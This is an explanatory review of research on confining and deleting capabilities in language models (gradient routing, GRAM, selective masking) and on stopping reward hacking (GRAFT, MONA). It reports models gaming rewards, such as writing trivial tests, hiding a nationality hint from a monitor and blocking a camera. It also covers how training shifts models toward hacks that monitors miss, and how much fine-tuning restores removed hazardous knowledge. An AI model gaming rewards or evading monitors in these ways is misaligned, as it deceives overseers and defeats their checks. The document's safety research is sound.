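A capability can largely be confined to a module and then removed if people can label enough of the data that teaches it. In language models of up to five billion parameters, deleting the module left a model about as capable as one that had never trained on the labelled text. When half of the labels were missing, deleting the module removed more of the capability than leaving out the labelled text did. However, the rest of the model keeps what it learned from related subjects. Some of the main tests of whether the capability could be recovered also used only a little further training.

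The target for a concept predictor's output determines what the predictor learns. Knowledge of virology has no single output to set a target for, because it affects a model's predictions in thousands of different sentences. Researchers who use gradient routing therefore label the training texts instead.

### A weight for every connection and every example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave this approach its general form. The computation in a network forms a graph, in which each node $v$ passes its value along edges to the nodes $u$ that use it. Backpropagation finds the effect of $v$ on the loss by adding up its effects through all these nodes. Gradient routing multiplies each term of the sum by a weight $\alpha$:

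$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $z_i$ is one piece of training data, $L$ is the loss, and the tilde marks a derivative that includes the weights. Each edge has its own weight for each piece of data. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 places a stop-gradient on that edge for that piece of data only. The weights apply only on the backward pass, so they do not change the network's output for the current example.

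In code, the method takes one additional line per layer:

```
out = layer(x)
x = mask * out + (1 - mask) * out.detach()
```

`detach()` applies a stop-gradient. Suppose a neuron outputs 4. With a mask of 1, the second line gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, and the gradient flows back through the first term. With a mask of 0, it gives 0 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 4, and no gradient flows back because the only nonzero term is the detached copy. A mask of 0.25 also gives 4 but lets a quarter of the gradient through.

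### Digits, California and virology

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws the image from it. The code consisted of 32 numbers. Gradients from images of the digits 0 to 4 could flow back only through the first 16, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. The researchers then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone, without letting its training change the code. This decoder could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it drew nearly the same image every time. Blocking gradients was not the only cause of the split, because the loss also penalised large values in the code to encourage the halves to specialise.

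Researchers tied a concept to a single number in a language model of 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they let gradients flow back through only one entry of the vector that each layer passes to the next, from layer 6 to layer 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted the gradients for those words. Adding a constant to the entry made the model write about California.

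To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call *Expand, Route, Ablate*. They add new neurons to some layers and train the network from scratch, steering the updates from the target texts towards the new neurons. On selected words in these texts, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. A negative rate trains the original neurons to predict the words worse. After training, they delete the new neurons and repair the damage with a few steps of training on other text.

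In the researchers' largest test, on a model of 700 million parameters, the deletion became selective only after the repair. They routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. The difference remained when the researchers left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

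### Absorption

The words "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up near "California" although nobody had routed them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. They suggest that training on routed data builds useful features in the chosen region, and that these features also help to predict related, unlabelled data. This would reduce the error on the related data, leaving the rest of the network with a weaker training signal to learn the same features.

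A two-parameter example shows how this could work. Suppose a model outputs $s + r$, where $s$ belongs to the shared part and $r$ to the removable region. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 6. Ordinary training changes both equally, so each ends at 3. Now let half of the examples have a label and update only $r$, while the other half update both. Training then updates $r$ on every example but $s$ on only half of them, so with small steps $r$ ends near 4 and $s$ near 2. Deleting $r$ leaves an output of about 2. If we instead discard the labelled examples and train $s$ alone on the rest, it reaches 6.

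*Data filtering*, the main alternative to routing, discards the labelled examples. It is hard to improve on when the labels are perfect, because the model is never trained on the unwanted material. If some labels are missing, the model learns from the unwanted examples that the filter missed, and absorption could give routing an advantage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this with a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. Whenever some of these stories lacked a label, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and this increase grew with the amount of routed data. An alternative design used one set of layers for forest stories and another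 for all other text. It failed unless every label was present, because unlabelled forest stories never passed through the forest layers and so those layers could not learn from them.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced *selective gradient masking*, a version of the method that is less damaging to the rest of the model. The original version masks the gradient on a neuron's output, which also changes the gradients of all earlier layers and does not protect the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards. Selective gradient masking computes all gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

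The second change affects the forward pass. When a text is labelled harmless, the removable region is set to zero, so the rest of the network has to process the text without it. Texts with the target label run through the whole network but update only the removable region. Unlabelled texts run through the whole network and update all of it.

The first experiment used a model of 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Its removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, deleting the region left the model as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, compared with 100% for filtering by definition. Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage, meaning what the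 parameters learned rather than what an interface value carries. The ratio stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

To look for absorption directly, they also removed all masks from a model trained with perfect labels and measured how much new texts would change each set of parameters, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text mainly changed the Spanish region, as expected if absorption occurs. However, the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone does not explain why so little Spanish ended up in them.

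The second experiment removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where articles classified as biology made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter dropped only these articles, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Shilov and colleagues measured removal as the share of training computation that an ordinary model could have skipped and still reached the same loss. On biology, this was 99% with masking and 95–96% with the filters. On the related subjects, it was 38% with masking, 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. Masking therefore removed the most biology, and it removed less knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter but more than the weak one.

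On general subjects, the model trained with masking did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The models trained on filtered data did better than the ordinary model because computation that would have gone to biology was used for other articles.

Strict isolation also made the masked model poor at biology before the deletion. It only matched an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, which matters to a developer who wants to offer the full model to some users. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the region and let biology texts update some of the shared parameters as well, this figure rose to 70% for the full model, but it also rose from 1% to 12% for the model after deletion.

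### GRAM: one core and several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) made this trade-off adjustable in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They want to offer different users different capabilities, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory but not for the public. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of capabilities, while their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), produces every combination in a single run.

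GRAM starts from an ordinary Transformer and adds several small *auxiliary modules* to each feed-forward layer, one for each sensitive subject. The original layer is the *core* module. The output of the enlarged layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core module, the other $E_i$ are the auxiliary modules, and each $m_i$ is 0 or 1. The core is always on. Deleting virology means setting the switch of its module to 0. The subject of each batch of training text determines which parts run and which learn:

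| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core; with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ also one random auxiliary module | All parts that run |
| Text on sensitive subject $i$ | Core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always; core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |
| Text without a label | All | All |

During training, the core includes all the shared parameters, such as the attention layers. The setting $p_{\text{cr}}$ trains the core to work with or without an auxiliary module, and $p_{\text{as}}$ lets some of the gradient from sensitive text update the core.

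Roland and colleagues measure success with a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its loss on a subject $D$ falls with the number of training steps. If $L_D^{-1}(\ell)$ is the number of steps at which the baseline reached loss $\ell$, the ratio for a model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}}, D)\big)}$$

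A ratio of 0.6 means that the model is as good at the subject as the baseline was after 60% of its training.

The first test used a model of 26 million parameters and Simple Stories, a set of two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering, which required training five separate models, and with MaxEnt, an *unlearning* method. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model after training. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted text.

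| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column. Stories about aliens use mostly the same words and grammar as other stories, so even a model that has never seen one predicts them fairly well, and a ratio of 0.77 doesn't necessarily mean the removal was poor. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was not.

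The second test used a model of 800 million parameters and real text. The sensitive subjects, which together made up 1% of the training data, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering did on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of five combinations of subjects, while GRAM needed only the computation of one run. Users can also switch on several modules at once, and performance held up with all four on, although the model had never trained that way.

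Roland and colleagues then compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both filtering and GRAM, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, while the ratios on general text and virology, the retained subject, stayed high. They suspect that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning language in general, whereas a large model also learns material that only the specialised texts contain. The results at the two largest sizes come from single runs. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unusually well on virology, because they had changed how they combined gradients within a batch without adjusting another setting to match.

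GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when labels were incomplete. With half of the data unlabelled, a 400-million-parameter GRAM model had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

### What does blocking the gradient add?

GRAM confines learning in two ways. First, a module that is switched off receives no gradient, so general text mostly does not train the virology module. Second, when the core and a module are both running on sensitive text, GRAM can block the gradient to the core. The setting $p_{\text{as}}$ controls how much of that gradient reaches the core, so varying it shows the effect of the blocking.

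On Simple Stories, with no blocking ($p_{\text{as}} = 1$), retained topics had a ratio of 1.04 and removed topics 0.89. Switching modules on and off was thus enough to produce some separation, but brief fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 0.97. With complete blocking ($p_{\text{as}} = 0$), removed topics fell to 0.69, and fine-tuning brought them back only to 0.78. But retained topics also fell, to 0.88, and general stories fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Blocking the gradient made the removal deeper and more durable, but it also meant that the core learned nothing from part of the data.

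Capabilities made of isolated facts may be removable without blocking updates to shared neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model of one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, of which each article was assigned 100 at random, based on its title. Every article updated both the shared neurons and its own. When the researchers replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article but kept facts that several articles mention. The resulting model closely matched one retrained without the article.

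Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to interference. Updates from millions of other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons, so an article's own neurons learn its unique facts first. The remaining error is then too small to push the shared neurons much towards storing these facts. This resembles absorption, but the shared neurons tend to keep whatever many sources have in common. That is desirable when one publisher withdraws an article, but not when a dangerous skill can be pieced together from hundreds of articles.

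Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method, training the core on general text, freezing it, and then training a small add-on (a low-rank adapter) for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM on the real data at every size. The method also isolates gradients, because the core is frozen before the adapters are trained and so receives no gradient from the sensitive subjects. The adapters did worse when several were active at once. With half the labels missing, they did no better than filtering, because the core had learned the unlabelled text before the adapters were added.

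### Better filters

The comparisons above used filters that drop entire articles or datasets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. One version leaves the tokens in the text but discards the gradients from predicting them. This is equivalent to gradient routing with a weight of 0 for those tokens in every part of the network.

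The filtering targeted medical knowledge in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model's. The token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in other subjects.

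Rathi and Radford also address poor labels. A developer can set the classifier to remove more text, including some harmless text, and with enough training computation even a weak classifier works well. Nobody has yet shown that routing removes more of a capability than such a token filter does, but routing has the advantage of keeping the full capability available to those permitted to use it.

### Models that already have the knowledge

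Gradient routing normally has to begin before the model learns the capability. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge in *mixture-of-experts* models that were already trained. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In each layer, the researchers copied eight experts that the model used more for target text than for ordinary text, then continued training. Target text updated only the copies and ordinary text updated only the original experts, while the router learned to send target text to the copies.

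Gradient masks alone removed little of one model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Its score on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 83.4% to 68.4% after it was trained with the masks and the copies were deleted. The masks keep new biology out of the original experts but do not remove what is already there. Adding rules for the router lowered the score only to 64.3%. Jin and colleagues therefore finish with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's internal response to the target text.

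The table shows scores on the same test for another model, Qwen3.5, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions. The researchers had removed the life-science parts from these instructions.

| Treatment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, but fine-tuned with the copies put back, then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

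After RMU alone, nearly all of the score came back without any training on biology, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. Moving the knowledge first made the removal more durable. The best result, in the last row, requires the copies to be present during fine-tuning to absorb any biology knowledge that returns. A developer can arrange this before release, but someone who downloads the public model does not have the copies, so the third row is closer to what that person would see after fine-tuning.

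### How hard is it to bring the capability back?

How much of a removed capability can be recovered depends on how much fine-tuning is done to restore it. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, regardless of model size. This was about a fifth of the text on that subject in the smallest model's full training data, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. Larger models resisted recovery more, but this may be partly because the test was relatively weaker for them. Roland and colleagues expect that much more fine-tuning would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

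Shilov and colleagues trained for longer, until the Wikipedia models matched the biology performance of a model trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after strict filtering or selective masking. For the last two methods, an attacker therefore had to supply about two thirds of the roughly 140 million tokens of biology in the original training set. An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect selective masking to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

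Related knowledge that stays in the core is harder to handle. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. Removing a module for virology papers leaves the chemistry, statistics and cell biology that the core learned elsewhere, and a capable model might work out some of the removed material from these. If developers remove more of this related knowledge, they lose useful knowledge too. One model that Jin and colleagues treated scored 68.2% on ten biology and health subjects of a general knowledge test, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone, while the scores on all other subjects differed by only one point.

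These experiments also measure removal mostly by prediction loss or multiple-choice questions, which don't directly show whether a person could still get dangerous help from the model.

### Knowing where without knowing how

Developers who use gradient routing know where a capability sits because they chose the place, but not how the parameters there produce it. Cloud and colleagues accept this, arguing that control over a few safety-critical properties might be enough without a full understanding of the network. In the California model, a person can raise one number and get text about California, but how earlier layers determine when to raise it is as opaque as before. GRAM's virology module can also be adjusted without being understood. As Roland and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose smoothly to about 0.98 and the ratio on general text stayed level,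 but the module itself is an ordinary network of unlabelled numbers.

A failed test after deletion is not enough to show where the knowledge was stored. The deleted module may have stored it, or the core may still store it but need the module to express it. In the second case, a little fine-tuning should restore the knowledge quickly, as it does after RMU. Fine-tuning restored GRAM's removed subjects about as slowly as it taught them to models trained on filtered data, which suggests that most of the knowledge was in the modules.

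The damage should also be specific to the chosen region. Jin and colleagues checked this in the model whose score fell from 79.4% to 64.3% when they deleted the copied experts. When they instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts, the score fell only to 78.9%. General knowledge was about equally good after either deletion.

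## Can rewards be kept from shaping parts of a system they should not shape?

In small experiments, rewards can largely be kept from shaping the wrong parts of a system. Researchers have kept language models from learning to cheat for reward, either by choosing which parameters an episode may update or by limiting how far back in time a reward can reinforce actions. Both methods can reduce performance, and both fail under conditions that a designer might not notice. The claim that they would work in much more capable systems rests mostly on arguments rather than experiments.

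### Why a reward reinforces so much

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward measures how well things went after the actions the agent took, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

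The simplest training rule credits every action with all the reward that came after it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward, and $T$ the last step of the *episode*, one complete attempt at a task. Many actions receive credit for rewards they did not help cause. As Demski explains in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), this makes learning noisier, but good actions still receive more credit than bad ones on average.

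Averaging removes credit from actions that made no difference, but not from reward hacking, because a hack that earned reward did make a difference. *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since the signal strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. In language models, that can be thousands of words of reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and notes that a reward for the outcome reveals little about which word, reasoning step or tool call produced it. More precise credit would not prevent hacking, though, because a step that set up a successful hack did help earn the reward.

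Developers often use a *monitor*, a program or a second model that checks for reward hacking, and subtract reward when it flags an episode. But every monitor misses some hacks, and these still earn as much reward as before, so training can shift the agent from the hacks the monitor catches to the ones it misses.

### A border between parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the gradient routing described in the previous section to reinforcement learning. The method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model each episode updates. The researchers freeze a trained language model and add two small groups of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active during training. An episode updates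 both adapters unless the monitor flags it, in which case it updates only the forget adapter. The researchers delete the forget adapter after training.

Evading the monitor does not increase the model's reward under this scheme, so training should not favour evasion. Two adjustments keep the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty or distorting what the retain adapter learns. The first doubles the forget adapter's update on flagged episodes, because the model would otherwise learn flagged behaviour at about half the usual speed.

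The training method has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each reward with the group's average. GRAFT's other adjustment is to compute this average from the unflagged answers alone. Suppose that two of four answers are flagged hacks with a reward of 1, one is an honest solution with a reward of 1, and one is a failure with a reward of 0. The average over all four is 0.75, so the honest solution would count as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two answers, so its training signal would be mostly negative. The average over the two unflagged answers is 0.5, so they count as +0.5 and −0.5.

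The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle that it could also pass by cheating in three ways. The monitor caught every instance of one type of cheating and no instances of the other two.

| Training | Episodes with hacking |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward alone | more than half |
| Reward with a penalty for flagged episodes | about 26% |
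| Both adapters updated on everything, forget adapter then deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

The model trained with the penalty never used the hack that the monitor could see, so its developers might have concluded that it did not hack at all. On a version of the puzzle with no way to hack, GRAFT's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The unrouted control's solve rate was about the same as GRAFT's, so the routing explains the difference in hacking but not the gain in skill.

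It is less clear why GRAFT also prevented hacks that the monitor could not detect. In this experiment, the model found the detectable hack early, and a model that already earns full reward gains nothing from finding another hack. Ward and colleagues also suggest that the forget adapter makes all hacking more likely during training. An undetectable hack then has a higher probability, so it causes a smaller update. Absorption, described in the previous section, might also direct more of that update to the forget adapter. However, gradient sizes did not clearly differ between the adapters in exploratory tests, so the evidence for absorption is weak.

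The largest model they tested, Qwen3-32B, learned by imitating recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacking, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the model to hack, the version trained with routing hacked in none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% after training on perfectly filtered data and about 80% for the unrouted control. Without such a prompt, most methods, including the control, hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks. Each method had only one training run, so this experiment offers little evidence that routing helps in ordinary use.

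### What GRAFT needs, and where it fails

During ordinary training, the retain adapter always runs together with the forget adapter, so nothing ensures that it will work alone. Ward and colleagues therefore also train it by itself in a second, "anchor" environment where hacking is impossible. For Qwen3-8B, this environment was a set of programming problems. Training on these problems alone barely improved the puzzle results, so the anchor problems do not explain the gain in skill.

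Leaving out the anchor made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B. It mattered much more in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, where performance fell to almost zero in two tasks and below the untrained model's in a third. A clean environment that resembles the real task may be hard to find. In the toy tasks, the researchers instead trained the retain adapter alone on the same task and subtracted reward for flagged episodes, which brings back a little of the penalty that GRAFT is meant to avoid.

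GRAFT cannot teach a skill that the model never shows. In one version of a sorting task, the model ended up hacking on every prompt, so it produced no honest solutions to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better there because it changed what the model tried. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter, because unflagged episodes update both adapters, and those skills are lost when the forget adapter is removed. Models trained with GRAFT often solved fewer toy tasks than models trained with a penalty, although they hacked less.

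The monitor also has to catch hacks that resemble the ones it misses. In an addition task, swapping the visible and invisible forms raised the hacking rate after deletion to about 60%. In the puzzle, GRAFT lost its lead when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards, did equally well. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail, and they do not estimate how common such tasks are in practice.

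### A border between time steps

Some hacks take several steps, and each step can look harmless to a monitor. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address these by stopping later rewards from travelling back to earlier actions. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent and a MONA agent choose the action at step $i$ to maximise different quantities:

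$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. In MONA's objective, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results of the agent's action. A MONA agent can therefore learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

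In one of the three experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model could therefore earn an average reward of 1 by using nationality, but at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without it.

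Ordinary training credits the rewrite with the reward for the decision, so a rewrite with a hidden hint about nationality can receive up to 0.6 more reward. MONA credits the rewrite only with the monitor's score, which does not change if the rewrite contains a hint the monitor cannot detect. In five runs of each method, ordinary training raised the reward above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more warmly for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers switched only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA models' reward stayed at about 0.4, and the switch did not affect them.

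The monitor may not be the reason the model hid the hint. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the hint. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a causal path leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trained to maximise. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to every later reward:

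$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

Under MONA, the agent chooses $a_i$ to maximise only the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the approval reward $r^A_i$, so the action's effects on later states can't increase what it maximises. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by misleading the overseer about the current step.

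### Tests, cameras and the role of approval

In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model typically learned to repeat one trivial test ten times and write a program that passed it without solving the problem. It scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden tests. Across ten runs per method, MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to program badly at the start, because it was already too good at such problems to improve. They suspect this affected how it explored and learned.

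In these two experiments, both methods received the same supervision and differed only in how far back in time a reward could reinforce actions. The difference in reward hacking therefore comes from that limit.

The third experiment used a simple agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in only one. Even an agent that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so under MONA, so the method can remove a learned hack as well as keep agents from discovering one.

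Without approval, short-sighted training made the agent safe but unable to solve the task, which it could do only by looking further ahead. Approval supplied the missing signal, as a local target would for module 1 of the two-parameter example after a stop-gradient cuts it off. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent again had to look further ahead to do well, and at some settings it could do so without hacking.

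### How hacking returns, and what MONA gives up

Approval has to be given before the outcome is known. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried a shortcut in which a frozen copy of the model decided on each rewrite, and they used its decision as the approval. The hacking came back because the model learned to sway the frozen copy with the tone of the rewrite. Asking better forecasters carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hint, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without saying why.

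MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that only stores the expected answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

The main drawback of MONA is that it can miss good strategies that nobody would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, and under MONA the later victory could not have made up for the low rating.

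In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals what an expert would collect, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Real approval will be imperfect, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, whose hacks developers can usually detect and fix. They suggest it for more capable systems, or where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. A designer can compromise by letting each reward affect a fixed number of earlier steps, though in the grid world, increasing that number also led to more hacking.

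The evidence comes from two two-step language tasks and a toy grid. A fourth experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the models did not settle into collusion even with ordinary training.

### When beliefs learn from rewards

Rewards can mislead an agent if they train the part of it that works out what is true. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) imagines a man, Ned, whose brain uses backpropagation to make every bad experience less likely in future. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards, he finds camping less appealing, as intended. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes make the bad experience less likely, and the learning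 rule can't distinguish between them.

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the usual protection. In *actor-critic* learning, a "critic" learns to predict how much reward will follow, and an "actor" learns to choose actions that raise the critic's prediction. The critic is trained for accuracy, so if it predicts 3 and the agent then collects 1, training lowers the prediction towards 1. If the critic were instead trained to make its prediction as high as possible, the prediction would rise regardless of the reward, and the actor would have nothing reliable to learn from.

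Demski argues that prediction and action get different feedback. An observation shows what the right prediction would have been, and therefore how to improve, while a reward shows only the result of the action taken. A learner therefore seems to need a protected layer that learns to predict and a second layer that learns to act from those predictions. Demski finds this unsatisfying because a fully sealed predictor could not take practical needs into account, such as which things are worth predicting, but letting those needs influence it risks corrupting it.

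Byrnes points out that brains use several learning signals. In a young songbird, the part of the brain that controls the song needs more reward when the song sounds better. But a bird that sings badly should practise more, so the part that decides how to spend the day needs the opposite signal. Byrnes suggests a similar separation for an advanced AI system that designs solar panels. The part that chooses what to say to people should learn only from a reward for clear and honest communication, because otherwise it might learn to manipulate them to get a better panel. The proposal does not include a worked-out design.

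### Two kinds of world model

A *world model* is a learned part that predicts what will happen, which an agent can use to plan. Dreamer, an agent that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains its world model and its policy on different objectives. The world model learns from recorded experience to reconstruct what the agent observed and to predict the rewards. The policy then learns from sequences that the model generates. In the original version, the gradient that trains the policy passes back through the world model but does not change its parameters. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the model's mistakes, but its gradient cannot make the model predict higher rewards.

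MuZero, an agent that reached top performance in Go, chess and Atari video games, learns a different kind of model. It turns the current situation into an internal state and predicts from it, step by step, what follows a series of actions. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives its loss over $K$ imagined steps as

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(\ell_\pi^k + \ell_v^k + \ell_r^k\big)$$

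The three terms are the errors in predicting the policy, the value (the total reward still to come) and the immediate reward. No term compares the internal state with what the agent observes. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it in economic terms, the model stays correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

Researchers call such a model *value-equivalent*. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $V$, the model $\hat P$ and the real world $P^*$ have to agree in every state on the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

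$$(T^{\pi}_{\hat P} V)(s) = (T^{\pi}_{P^*} V)(s)$$

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 2, or state B, worth 8. A model that always predicts state C, worth 5, gives the correct expected value, even though the action never leads to C. If the agent's goal changes so that A is worth 8, B 2 and C 0, the true expected value is still 5, but the model now gives 0.

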